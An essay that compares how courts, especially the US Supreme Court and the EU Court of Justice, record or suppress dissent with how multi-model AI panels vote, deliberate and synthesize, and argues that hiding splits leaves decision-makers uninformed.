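# Dissenting opinions and minority reports as models for how AI systems report disagreement

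## What it means to record disagreement

A dissenting opinion is a separate text in which a member of a deciding body, usually a judge, explains why they disagree with the body's result. A minority report accompanies a committee's main report and gives the position and reasons of the members who did not accept it. Both exist because groups often have to give one answer before their members agree. Courts, scientific assessment bodies, drug regulators and intelligence agencies have each settled on a way to show the remaining disagreement to the decision-maker (the person or body that receives the output and must act on it) or to keep it out of view. Developers of AI systems now face the same choice, because many of them use AI panels, in which several models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, with or without discussion.

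Suppose a city engineer asks a panel of five models whether an old road bridge can take heavier trucks for another five years. Three answer yes and two answer no. A sixth model, the synthesizer, reads the five answers and writes the only output the engineer sees, which is a single confident paragraph that answers yes.

The engineer does not learn that two of the five answers were no, or why. Perhaps both took into account that the last inspection took place before a flood, and the other three did not. The paragraph also doesn't show whether the three yes answers came from three different models or from one model run three times.

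Suppose five models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, neither answer is more likely beforehand, and the models are independent, meaning that one model's error does not make another's more likely. A 5 to 0 answer is then right about 99% of the time, a 4 to 1 answer about 93%, and a 3 to 2 answer 70%. The 3 to 2 answer is no better than asking one model, because the two opposing votes cancel two of the three in favour. Without the vote count, the engineer cannot tell which of these probabilities applies. If the five models are copies that make the same mistakes, even a 5 to 0 answer may be little more than 70% likely to be right.

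Medical researchers have built something close to this panel. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) gave 100 written eye cases to councils of four models. The models answered separately and ranked one another's anonymous answers, and then one model, acting as chair, wrote the council's answer. With the strongest commercial models, the council gave the right diagnosis in 95.0% of cases, compared with an average of 90.8% for its members. The researchers made the chair's answer look like a single model's so that the graders could not tell them apart. This was good experimental practice, but it also meant that a minority's diagnosis could appear only in the list of alternatives, with no sign that any member had put it first.

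### Ways to report a split

A body that ends its discussion with a split vote, such as 3 to 2, has more options than staying silent about the disagreement or reporting it in full. For the bridge, the options would look roughly like this.

| Form of report | What the engineer receives | What the engineer still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bare result | "The bridge can take the trucks." | Any sign of disagreement |
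| Vote count | "Yes, 3 to 2." | The reasons on either side |
| Range or confidence term | "Probably safe", or "safe for two to eight years" | Whether all five were half-sure or two were firmly opposed |
| Footnote | The yes answer, with a note that two models thought the inspection too old | The argument behind the note |
| Signed separate opinion | The yes answer, plus a reasoned text under the name of each model that disagreed | A joint position, if the objectors differ among themselves |
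| Full minority report | The yes answer, plus the objectors' shared findings, evidence and advice | Little, provided the engineer reads it |

A consensus report is a single text that all members accept, with no separate statement of disagreement. It can use a range or a confidence term, but it has no place for an objector's own argument. Dissenting opinions and minority reports take longer to write and read, and for many questions the result alone is enough.

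Confidence scores deserve some suspicion because they are easily mistaken for a record of disagreement. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reproduces the prompt for a moderator model that steps in when debating agents fail to agree. The moderator must choose the most likely answer and end its response with only that answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 could mean that every model on the panel had limited confidence, or that three models were certain of one answer and two were equally certain of another. An engineer might order more tests in the first case, but in the second it makes more sense to find out what the two dissenting models based their answer on.

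Some commercial products already report disagreement between models. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, describes a feature called Council that keeps two complete reports, one from an Anthropic model and one from an OpenAI model, and adds a cover letter on where they agree and diverge. The reports resemble signed separate opinions, but neither is a dissent because the two models reach no joint decision. A similar Perplexity feature combines the output of three models into one answer but, according to the technology news site CIOL, marks where they differ.

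### What the members disagree about

The same 3 to 2 split can have different causes. The two models that answered no may predict faster corrosion than the other three, which is a disagreement about facts. They may share the others' forecast but rate a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure as too high for a school bus route, which is a disagreement about values. Or they may have interpreted "can take" as "meets the legal load rating" while the others interpreted it as "will not collapse", in which case the two groups answered different questions.

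*The Many as One*, by the legal theorists Kornhauser and Sager (2004), gives examples of each. Three policymakers agree that drastic cuts in car emissions are right if warming would otherwise be severe and no new technology will prevent it, and they differ only in their forecasts. Citizens disagree about abortion law because some hold that abortion takes a person's life, while others want to ease the restrictions, some for the sake of equality and some for autonomy. Three friends are choosing a restaurant. Patricia and Lisa judge by the food and disagree about which restaurant's is better. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but votes with Patricia for the bistro because it is around the corner. The bistro wins 2 to 1, although two of the three friends think the other restaurant has better food.

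Nobody needs to sort out the friends' reasons because, according to Kornhauser and Sager, the friends are pooling preferences, over which each person has the final say. A judgment answers to a standard outside the person who makes it, so the reasons for it can be right or wrong. Most of what people ask AI panels calls for judgment, and the kind of disagreement determines what the decision-maker should do next. A new inspection may settle the corrosion forecast, but it will not settle how much risk a school bus route should carry. That decision belongs to the engineer or the city council, and no majority of models has the standing to make it for them. If the models read the question differently, the engineer can ask it again in clearer words. Such misunderstandings are easy to miss in research summaries, where two conflicting estimates may cover different years or populations.

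### How an AI panel arrives at one output

The simplest method is a majority vote, in which each model answers alone and a program returns the most common answer. The argument for this method goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. Language models' errors are often not independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes how shared training data and mutual influence can lead many agents to the same wrong answer by similar reasoning, so that they outvote the few that are right.

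Other systems use multi-agent deliberation, in which AI agents exchange arguments over one or more rounds before the system produces a joint answer. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), three small models from different companies each gave a private answer with a short reason. They then entered a simulated chat room, where they were told to try to reach consensus and took turns until all three agreed on a value or ten rounds had passed. Afterwards each gave a private answer again. When the task was to rate 100 machine-learning papers, every discussion ended in agreement, and for 82 of the papers the final private ratings matched the agreed value exactly. Deliberation made the ratings more accurate but left almost no disagreement to report, so anyone who wanted a record of it would have had to save the initial private answers.

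The rule for ending a discussion also matters, because it can produce a vote count that blurs a real difference of opinion. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) ran the same debates under seven rules. Three required agreement from more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents. The other four were votes: one vote each, a ranking, 25 points to share out, or approval of as many answers as an agent liked. Under the approval rule, the panels failed to reach a decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve everything. The agents were Llama 3 models, which are now old, and newer models may be less agreeable. Discussion can also remove a correct minority opinion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that in panels of similar models, minority judges who were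 right gave way more often than those who were wrong.

Voting works poorly when the answer is an essay or a plan, because no two answers match, so developers use a synthesizer, a model that combines the responses into one. A widely used synthesizer prompt, reprinted in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), instructs the model to produce "a single, high-quality response". The prompt includes a warning that some of the responses may be biased or incorrect, but no instruction to say where they conflict. The prompts in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) similarly instruct a representative agent to form "one final conclusion" from everyone's views.

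Some systems combine these methods. In *pAI/MSc* (2026), a system for research on machine-learning theory, three models draft separately and criticise one another's drafts over several rounds, then a fourth writes one authoritative version. Its designers rejected voting because they thought a majority would settle on the blandest option. The fourth model must give its reasons when it chooses between conflicting drafts.

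*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial measure of how much is lost when several models' answers are merged. Wu, Li and colleagues had three models answer 100 research questions and merged the answers in two ways. They then looked at the grading items that exactly one of the three answers had covered. A one-step merger kept 43.7% of them. A two-step method, in which one model first sorted the claims and conflicts into notes and a second call wrote from the notes, kept 51.1%. These items are more often details and qualifications than rival verdicts, so the figures do not measure lost dissents directly, but a point that only one model makes evidently has about an even chance of reaching the reader.

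It is disputed whether synthesis yields better answers. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared it with having a judge model pick the best single answer. The judging panel did not prefer the blended text to one strong model's answer in any of the 42 tasks. Win rates shrank by 53 to 67% when independent judges repeated the grading, though the ranking of methods held. The eye-disease councils seem to show the opposite, partly because Misaghi and colleagues compared each council with the average of its members, while Maryanskyy and colleagues used a single strong model as the baseline.

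### Three judges and a contract

A panel that publishes its vote count may still leave out the most useful information about its disagreement. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) first set out the standard example, which comes from law. A plaintiff sues for breach of contract before three judges. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. All three judges accept this rule and apply it correctly.

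| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant breach it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

The defendant wins if the court votes on the outcome, but the plaintiff wins if it votes on each issue and then applies the law to the results. Legal theorists call this conflict the doctrinal paradox, and it does not arise in most cases.

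A vote count includes only the result in the bottom right-hand cell, not liable by 2 to 1. Judges B and C each reject the other's ground for that result, and a majority of the court rejects each ground, but a reader who saw only the count would suppose that B and C agree. The count would be the same if both had found that there was no valid contract, though that ruling would be far more solid and far more useful to anyone else who had signed the same document.

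Written reasons bring out the difference. Judge B explains that the contract was valid and the defendant kept to it. Judge C writes a concurring opinion, a separate text by a member who accepts the result for different or additional reasons, and Judge A dissents. A reader with all three texts can rebuild the whole table. (In the United States Supreme Court, a result without majority reasoning behind it is called a plurality ruling.)

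Mongin (2018) observes in *Judgment Aggregation* that each way of counting votes has an advantage: voting on the outcome respects the judges' final views, and voting on the issues gives the court a rationale. Neither method is clearly more accurate. Whenever a majority of judges favours liability, majorities also support both underlying issues, but majorities on both issues don't guarantee a majority for liability, as the table shows. Voting on the issues therefore finds defendants liable more often, so it misses fewer real breaches but holds more innocent parties liable. Kornhauser and Sager favour no fixed rule and would have the judges vote on which method to use.

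The problem is not limited to these two methods. Mongin sets out a theorem about groups that must judge several propositions as tightly connected as those in the contract case, with the legal rule counted among them. No procedure can always give complete and consistent answers while meeting four demands that seem modest: the group decides each proposition by looking only at its members' views on that proposition, a unanimous view always stands, extra support never turns acceptance into rejection, and no single member dictates the results.

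If three AI models disagreed in the same way as the judges, a synthesizer writing one coherent paragraph would have to drop the legal rule that all three accept, contradict a majority of them about the contract, the breach or the liability, or leave out one of those points. A good writer could make any of these versions read smoothly, and the user would have no way to tell that there had been a choice.

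Reasons for a dissent take effort to write and time to read, so it is fair to ask what good they do. Two questions apply to every body that might record its dissents, whether its members are judges, scientists or language models. The first is how recording dissent affects the quality of the decision. A written objection may force the majority to repair its argument, but members who know their objections will be recorded may also harden their positions or keep quiet. The second is whether the decision-maker uses the record. A careful account of the flood and the outdated inspection doesn't help the city engineer if nobody opens the file before the trucks start to cross.

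## Signed dissents in the United States Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has nine justices, and five votes decide a case. Any justice who disagrees with the result may publish a signed dissent alongside the ruling. The dissent has no legal force, so it doesn't change the outcome, and every lower court must follow the majority. A dissenter can only hope to persuade someone who acts later or elsewhere, such as an undecided colleague, a future justice or a member of Congress.

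### From the conference to the published ruling

After hearing argument, the justices meet without clerks or staff. The Chief Justice speaks first and the others follow in order of seniority, each explaining a view and casting a tentative vote. If the Chief Justice is in the majority, he chooses who will write the opinion of the Court. If not, the longest-serving justice in the majority chooses. The choice matters because the writer proposes the grounds for the ruling, which can be broad or narrow. Adam Feldman, a scholar who keeps statistics on the Court, told The Washington Times (2026) that Chief Justice Roberts often takes the big cases himself.

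The justice writing for the majority sends a draft to all the other justices. Those who join it accept its reasoning as well as its result, and with a full bench, four others must join before it becomes the opinion of the Court. Some justices join at once, while others ask for changes first or wait to see the dissent. A justice who accepts only the result writes an opinion concurring in the judgment, and one who joins the majority but has something to add writes an ordinary concurrence. The dissenters circulate their own drafts, and the two sides revise in response to each other, sometimes for months.

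In argued cases, the Court normally waits until all the opinions are ready and releases them as one document. A list near the front names the author of each opinion and the justices who joined it, sometimes specifying which parts they joined, so readers can see which justices accepted each argument.

Dissenters can also show how strongly they disagree by summarising their dissent aloud in the courtroom on the day of the ruling, after the majority's author has summarised the majority opinion. Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2007), who sat on the Court from 1993 to 2020, said in her lecture *The Role of Dissenting Opinions* that an oral dissent signals that the majority is "not just wrong, but importantly and grievously misguided". The justices had read out seven dissents in the term before her lecture, a record at the time, and six of them came in 5 to 4 cases. Ginsburg had done it only six times in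 her previous thirteen terms. The signal depends on that restraint, because nobody would take much notice if every dissenter did it every time.

### How a draft dissent changes a ruling

Conference votes are not final. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) cites a count by the political scientists Maltzman and Wahlbeck of votes that changed between conference and publication. In the 1969 to 1985 terms, at least one justice switched in 36.6% of cases, although an individual justice switched in only 7.5% on average. Most switches were towards the majority. Justice Byron White, for example, joined the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he had started in the minority, and went the other way in only 3.3%. The published split therefore tends to understate how much the justices disagreed when they first voted.

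Occasionally a draft dissent gains enough votes to become the opinion of the Court. Ginsburg once wrote a dissent for herself and one colleague that became the Court's opinion, with only two justices dissenting. If all nine justices took part, five of them had changed sides.

More often, a draft dissent changes the majority's text. Ginsburg wrote the 1996 ruling that the Virginia Military Institute, a state college, could not refuse to admit women. Justice Antonin Scalia was the only dissenter, and Ginsburg said his dissent made her published opinion far better than her first draft. She thought nothing improves a majority opinion as much as an impressive dissent. This is one justice's account of her own work, but it is plausible that a draft dissent helps the majority's author see where the argument is weak while there is still time to fix it.

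*Minority Will* presents a formal model in which the majority has another reason to pay attention to a dissent. The model's central assumption is that lower courts may sometimes read the law in light of the dissent, so the majority's author has to write with that possibility in mind.

Some dissents are never published. Justice Louis Brandeis, who served from 1916 to 1939, would withdraw one if the majority softened its opinion, or if he thought the ruling too limited to do much harm. Epstein and colleagues describe a similar bargain on the federal courts of appeals, the level below the Supreme Court, where three judges usually hear a case. A judge who feels strongly can threaten to write a dissent that will embarrass the other two and take up their time, and one of them may give way.

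They also suggest that published dissents are usually "mistakes", because a dissenter with a really damaging point would have won a concession and had no need to publish. This probably goes too far for the Supreme Court, where justices often disagree about principles that no concession would satisfy. Still, the published dissents are a skewed sample of the objections that judges raise, because some of the best objections win concessions and so never appear in a dissent.

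### Rulings without a majority opinion

After a plurality ruling, in which no five justices agree on the reasons, lower courts have to work out what rule, if any, the case laid down. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Court told them to follow the position of the justices who supported the result "on the narrowest grounds".

The dispute in *Marks* went back to a 1966 case about the erotic novel *Fanny Hill*. Six justices had voted to reverse a Massachusetts ruling that the book was obscene. Three of them thought a state could ban such a book only if, among other things, it was utterly without redeeming social value. Two others thought the Constitution protected even obscene books, and the sixth had his own test. Those two would protect any book that the first three would, so the three justices' test had five votes in practice. In *Marks* the Court treated that test as the law from 1966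 until a later case replaced it.

The *Marks* rule works when one position fits inside another, but it fails in the contract case, where neither Judge B's ground nor Judge C's is narrower. The same problem has arisen in real cases, including *Freeman v. United States* (2011), which concerned whether prisoners with a certain kind of plea agreement could seek shorter sentences after the sentencing guidelines changed. Four justices said they generally could, and four said they could not. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, alone, said it depended on whether the agreement relied on the guidelines. Most appeals courts followed her opinion, but two found no shared reasoning to follow. In 2018, a clear majority of the Supreme Court settled the sentencing question but left the *Marks* rule unchanged.

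When justices reach the same result for different reasons, the vote count can be ambiguous. In June 2026 the Court ruled against President Trump on birthright citizenship. *How did Trump do in the most recent U.S. Supreme Court term?* (Schramm, 2026) gives the vote as 5 to 4 on the constitutional question, or 6 to 3 counting Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who relied on a federal statute. For a member of Congress, this distinction matters more than the count, because Congress can rewrite a statute but cannot overrule five justices on what the Constitution means.

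### From one opinion to many

In the Court's first years, each justice gave his own opinion in turn, following the British custom. John Marshall, Chief Justice from 1801 to 1835, replaced this practice with a single opinion of the Court, which he usually wrote. Justices could still write separately, but for more than a century they did so sparingly, and in a typical term only about one case in ten had a dissent.

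Dissents became common soon after Harlan Fiske Stone became Chief Justice in 1941. By the end of the decade, more than half of the Court's cases had one. Historians offer several explanations. A 1925 law had let the Court choose most of its own cases, so fewer easy ones reached it. Stone had often dissented himself and did little to discourage others, and President Franklin Roosevelt's appointees disagreed sharply among themselves. Dissents remained common after that. By the count of Epstein and colleagues, 62% of cases between 1952 and 2008 had one.

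The most recently completed term began in October 2025 and ended in October 2026. Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* gives these figures for the 57 cases that the Court decided by written opinion after argument:

| Vote | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No dissent | 25 | 44% |
| 8 to 1 or 7 to 2 | 9 | 16% |
| 6 to 3 | 16 | 28% |
| 5 to 4 | 7 | 12% |

The Court's own labels mark 23 of the cases as unanimous, though in 7 of those the justices agreed only on the judgment. In 13 of the 16 cases that split 6 to 3, the six justices appointed by Republican presidents outvoted the three appointed by Democrats. Schramm, using figures from the news site SCOTUSblog, reports that such splits rose from 9% of cases in the 2024–25 term to 22.7% in 2025–26. The share of unanimous decisions barely changed from the earlier term's 42%, a figure Truscott and Feldman give in *Download the SCOTUSblog Stat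 Pack for the 2024-25 term*. Terms with similar shares of unanimous decisions can thus have quite different patterns of disagreement in the remaining cases.

Alongside the 57 rulings, the justices published 42 dissents and 52 concurrences of various kinds, none of them written by the Chief Justice.

Unanimity is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2012), in *Are Even Unanimous Decisions in the United States Supreme Court Ideological?*, argue that when little is at stake, even a slight reluctance to dissent will produce a 9 to 0 vote. The figures for argued cases also leave out the Court's emergency rulings, which decide what happens while a case is still in the lower courts. Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, counted 133 of these by the full Court in the same term, with divisions along ideological lines. Some came without explanation,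 including a September order about deporting migrants to countries other than their own. A dissenter from an unexplained order can give reasons but has no majority argument to answer, which leaves little basis for the exchange of drafts that Ginsburg valued.

### Two dissents that prevailed

*Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) concerned a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. Homer Plessy had sat in a carriage for white passengers to challenge the law. The Court upheld it by 7 to 1, with Justice John Marshall Harlan dissenting. Harlan wrote that everyone knew the law was meant to keep Black passengers out of white carriages, not the reverse. "Our Constitution is color-blind," he wrote, and he predicted that the ruling would prove as harmful as *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans.

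Harlan's colleagues had already rejected his argument, and Congress was not going to act on it, so his realistic audience was a future Court. Fifty-eight years later, in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), all nine justices ruled that segregation in public schools was unconstitutional.

It is less clear how much the dissent contributed. Thurgood Marshall, who led the legal campaign against segregation and argued *Brown*, admired it and, according to a colleague, read it aloud for encouragement. But Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion in *Brown* does not cite it. Warren relied on segregation's effects on schoolchildren and did not adopt Harlan's principle that the law must be blind to colour. Dissenters also cannot control who later uses their arguments. In 2007 Justice Clarence Thomas invoked Harlan's principle in support of striking down two cities' plans to keep their schools racially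 mixed, while the dissenters in that case saw themselves as the heirs of *Brown*.

*Brown*, the most celebrated vindication of a dissent, is also the best-known case for not dissenting. The justices were divided when they first discussed it. Warren, who became Chief Justice before the second hearing, worked to unite them, and Justice Stanley Reed gave up his plan to dissent. Ginsburg thought unanimity gave the opinion extra weight. The Court was unanimous again four years later, when officials in Little Rock, Arkansas, resisted desegregation and all nine justices signed a joint opinion.

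Ginsburg's dissent in *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007) had a different audience. Lilly Ledbetter was the only female area manager at a tire plant in Alabama. By the end of 1997 her fifteen male counterparts earned 15 to 40% more than she did, and a jury found that the reason was probably her sex. Federal law gave employees 180 days to complain of a discriminatory act. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the period ran from each decision about her pay, which meant she had complained years too late.

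Ginsburg answered by describing how people find out they are underpaid. The gap starts small, and employees rarely know what their colleagues earn. A woman who sues early will probably lose for lack of evidence, but if she waits until the evidence is strong, she will miss the deadline. Ginsburg would have treated every unequal paycheck as a new violation. She also wrote that Congress could put things right: "The ball is in Congress' court."

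The House of Representatives passed a bill nine weeks after the ruling. The White House threatened a veto, and in 2008 the bill's supporters in the Senate fell short of the votes they needed. After that year's elections, Congress passed the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act, and President Barack Obama signed it on January 29, 2009. Under the act, each paycheck that reflects a discriminatory decision starts a new period for filing a complaint, as Ginsburg had proposed.

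| | Harlan in *Plessy* | Ginsburg in *Ledbetter* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of law | The Constitution | A federal statute |
| Main audience | Later justices | Congress |
| Remedy | Reject racial classification by law | Count each unequal paycheck as a violation |
| Who acted | The Supreme Court, in 1954 | Congress and the president, in 2009 |
| Time taken | 58 years | 20 months |

Ginsburg had the easier task, because an ordinary majority in Congress can amend a statute. She also made her dissent easier to use by explaining what was wrong with the rule in practice, supplying a replacement and saying who had the power to adopt it. But the dissent was only one reason the bill became law. Ledbetter also campaigned for it, and the veto threat disappeared because voters elected a different president.

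### How often anyone uses a dissent

People who defend dissents tend to cite ones that later prevailed. Ginsburg's lecture allows a fairer test because she named some before anyone knew how they would turn out. She quoted Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, who called a dissent an appeal "to the intelligence of a future day", and gave three examples. The first was Benjamin Curtis's dissent in *Dred Scott*. The other two were from the term that had just ended: Stephen Breyer's in the 2007 school case, and her own against the Court's approval of a federal ban on an abortion procedure.

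Curtis's view prevailed through a civil war and a constitutional amendment, not because the Court changed its mind. The law has moved further away from the views of Breyer and Ginsburg. In 2022 the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and in 2023 it ruled against the use of race in university admissions. Future justices may still side with Breyer and Ginsburg, and nobody can show that their appeal to the future has failed, because it has no deadline.

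Epstein and colleagues used a less selective sample, all the Supreme Court opinions from the 1963, 1980 and 1990 terms that met their criteria, and counted how often later opinions cited the majority and the dissent. In the 206 cases with a single dissenting opinion, the Supreme Court later cited the majority opinion 7.81 times on average and the dissent 0.24 times, a ratio of 32 to 1. In later courts of appeals opinions, the ratio was 94 to 1. The Supreme Court never cited 175 of the 206 dissents, or 85%. Dissents did slightly better in cases that had two or more of them, with a ratio of 19 to 1. Dissents written in the courts of appeals fared worst, with 72 of the 80 in the sample never cited by later judges of the same court.

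These numbers are a useful corrective, but they leave out much of what a dissent can do. Lower courts have to follow the majority, so they have little reason to cite a dissent. If a draft dissent improves the majority opinion, no citation records the improvement. Citation counts also omit the 2009 act and the part Harlan's dissent played in *Brown*. The data are good evidence that judges seldom return to a dissent when they write later opinions, but much weaker evidence about whether the dissent was worth writing.

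Smelcer found in *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court* that, other things being equal, later Courts were more likely to cite and discuss dissents that were clearly written and well grounded in legal sources.

The strongest evidence that people with power read dissents comes from how the Supreme Court chooses its cases. It receives far more petitions than it can hear, and the justices' clerks write memos on them that mention whether any judge dissented below. Epstein and colleagues used these memos to study petitions from the terms of 1986 to 1993. The Court agreed to hear 1.7% of cases in which the appeals court had been unanimous and 9.0% of those with a dissent. Some of that difference must arise because hard or important cases attract both dissents and the justices' interest. The comparison did not control for this, although they cite other studies that did and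 reached consistent results. A dissent can be useful here without winning the argument, because it only has to alert the justices that a case deserves a second look.

### What dissent costs

Dissenting takes time, and it also makes work for the majority. In the courts of appeals, majority opinions averaged about 3,350 words when nobody dissented. Epstein and colleagues estimated that a dissent added nearly 1,400 words, after allowing for differences such as the court's workload and whether it was reversing the decision below. In argued Supreme Court cases, a single dissent added about 1,000 words to the majority opinion if its author mentioned the dissent. If the author didn't mention it, the increase was under 300 words and could have been due to chance.

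The three authors treat the extra words as a burden that the dissenter imposes on colleagues, who may resent it. But when the majority uses those words to answer an objection, they are also the benefit that Ginsburg described. Word counts don't show whether a longer opinion is also a better one.

Their larger claim is that these costs produce "dissent aversion", meaning that judges who disagree often keep quiet. They begin with a simple model. Suppose each of *n* judges independently favours the appellant with probability *p*, and a judge who ends up in the minority is willing to say so with probability *d*. The chance that a case has a dissent is then

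*d* × [1 − *pⁿ* − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that the vote is not unanimous. If *p* is 0.9 and every judge in the minority dissents, a panel of three produces a dissent in 27% of cases and a bench of nine in 61%, roughly double the rate. The actual gap is much wider. About 62% of Supreme Court cases have a dissent, compared with about 8% of published decisions in the courts of appeals. Epstein and colleagues attribute much of the gap that bench size does not explain to judges who disagree without dissenting.

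The gap in dissent rates alone does not prove that appeals judges silently disagree. Appeals courts have to take the cases that litigants bring, while the Supreme Court picks difficult ones. If appeals judges each favoured the same side with probability 0.97, the formula would give a dissent rate of about 9% without any silent disagreement. The study reduced this problem by leaving out unpublished decisions, which tend to be easier, but could not remove it.

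Their evidence on workload is more persuasive. Across the twelve regional appeals courts between 1990 and 2006, a 10% heavier caseload per judge was associated with a dissent rate about 7% lower. A heavier caseload leaves judges less time to write dissents but gives them no obvious reason to agree more. After the old Fifth Circuit was split into two courts in the early 1980s, dissents in the region fell from 3.6% of cases to 1.7%. Their explanation is a rising caseload rather than the smaller number of judges. Where dissent is optional and takes effort, a missing dissent may mean either that the judges agreed or that they were too busy to write one.

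Justices sometimes choose not to publish a dissent when they disagree. Ginsburg tried to follow Brandeis, who thought it was usually more important for the law to be settled than to be settled correctly. She gave the example of an ambiguous clause in the tax code, where people need to know the rule and Congress can change it if the Court has misread the clause. Brandeis's admirers thought his dissents had more force because he published so few.

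### Whether the public accepts a divided ruling

Warren sought a unanimous opinion in *Brown* because he believed that people more readily accept a ruling when the judges all agree. Researchers have tested this belief with survey experiments. Typically, they describe a ruling to each participant, randomly vary whether the vote was unanimous or divided, and ask whether the participant supports the decision.

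Bentsen's *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* reports that earlier American studies generally found that unanimity raised support for rulings. But in experiments by the political scientist Michael Salamone, dissent could make a ruling more acceptable to people who disliked it. The likely reason is procedural justice, the sense that a decision was made fairly. People on the losing side can see that someone on the court understood their position and argued for it.

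Bentsen ran the first such study outside the United States, a survey experiment on how people react to dissents from the Supreme Court of Norway. The results also went against the common view that dissent damages public support. Norway is a useful comparison because American respondents may associate a 6 to 3 vote with the presidents who appointed the justices. Still, participants in these experiments read a short description and answer questions about it, without having to obey the ruling or live with its consequences.

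Evidence about compliance is less favourable to dissent. *The dilemma of dissent*, on the political science blog The Loop, describes research by its author and Øyvind Stiansen on international human rights judgments, which governments must carry out largely of their own accord. The research found good reasons for courts to keep their disagreements private, because governments were less likely to comply when the judges had been divided. A dissent can give a reluctant government an excuse not to comply.

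## Courts that publish no dissents: the Court of Justice of the European Union

The Court of Justice of the European Union has never published a dissent or a vote count. It has one judge from each of the 27 member states, and its rulings on EU law bind national courts. The research described on The Loop suggests that governments comply less readily with divided judgments, which would give a court a reason to hide its divisions.

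The six states that founded the Court in the 1950s all kept judges' votes secret in their own courts. Most European countries have since moved away from that tradition. *Dissenting opinions in the Supreme Courts of the Member States* (Raffaelli, 2012), a study for the European Parliament, found that only seven of the then 27 member states never let judges publish separate opinions. Five of the seven were founders. The sixth founder, Germany, had changed its rule in 1970.

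### How the judges write one text

A chamber of three or five judges hears most cases, and a Grand Chamber of fifteen takes the important ones. One judge, the rapporteur, circulates a note that can serve as the basis for the judgment, and judges who disagree reply with their own notes. If the differences are serious, the judges meet without interpreters and look for a text they can all accept. If they can't find one, they vote and the majority prevails.

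According to Raffaelli, outvoted judges at the Court of Justice keep working on the judgment they voted against and suggest improvements to it. A dissenter on the US Supreme Court would instead start writing a separate opinion. The Court of Justice's published judgment names the judges who sat and the rapporteur, but readers cannot tell whether a Grand Chamber voted 15 to 0 or 8 to 7.

The Court's Statute makes deliberations secret, but that need not rule out dissents, since American justices also deliberate in secret and still publish them. Raffaelli concludes that the ban on dissents comes from the Court's interpretation of its Statute, so the judges might be able to lift it without new legislation. But Rodin (2015), a judge at the Court, lists the lack of dissents among the features that outsiders control, along with the judges' renewable six-year terms. Which view is right determines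 whether reformers have to persuade the judges or the member states.

### What this does to the reasoning

Many lawyers find the Court's judgments cryptic. Raffaelli collects complaints that the reasoning is too short, sometimes passes over counter-arguments, and can contain partly conflicting views without indicating which one the Court adopts. Critics blame the need for compromise. Diritti Comparati's *Opinion 2/13 of the CJEU* cites the legal scholar Johansen's point that most of the Court's decisions are compromises, which makes their reasoning less clear. The three judges in the contract case would face the same difficulty if they had to sign one text.

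In rare cases, a national court found the Court of Justice's answer so ambiguous that it sent the same case back. Giorgio Gaja, a legal scholar whom Raffaelli quotes, observed that short reasons give readers less to criticise and leave the Court freer in later cases, but he thought such judgments "hardly persuade".

Secrecy is probably not the whole explanation. The German Federal Constitutional Court wrote long, fully argued judgments in the 1950s and 1960s, before its judges could dissent in public. Separate opinions can also make the law harder to follow, as the American plurality rulings show.

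### The advocate general

In cases that raise a new point of law, readers get one reasoned alternative. One of the Court's eleven advocates general, who advise the judges but have no vote, publishes a signed opinion on how the Court should decide the case, usually some months before the judgment. Some historians think the founders created the office to make up for the lack of dissents.

In 2014, for example, the Court had to decide whether the EU could join the European Convention on Human Rights under a draft agreement. Advocate General Juliane Kokott thought the agreement was compatible with the EU treaties if the parties clarified certain points. The Court held that it was incompatible. Readers can compare the two texts to see where the arguments differ, but the Court does not reveal whether any of the judges agreed with Kokott.

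An advocate general writes before the judges deliberate, so cannot answer the majority's reasoning. When the judges follow the advice, as they reportedly do in a high share of cases, readers have no published argument for the other side. Sometimes the judges reach the recommended result through different reasoning and don't mention the advocate general's arguments. Raffaelli points out that readers then can't tell whether the judges rejected those arguments, tacitly accepted them or ignored them. The opinion is good evidence that a case could have gone the other way, but it doesn't show how the judges split.

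### Who defends the silence

Most defenders of the no-dissent rule are current or former EU judges. They worry about pressure from governments, which nominate the judges and decide every six years whether to renominate them. A judge who publicly voted against the home government in an expensive case might not get a second term. This argument has little force for an AI panel, because a language model has no career to protect. However, a developer who wanted smoother answers could drop the models that disagreed most often.

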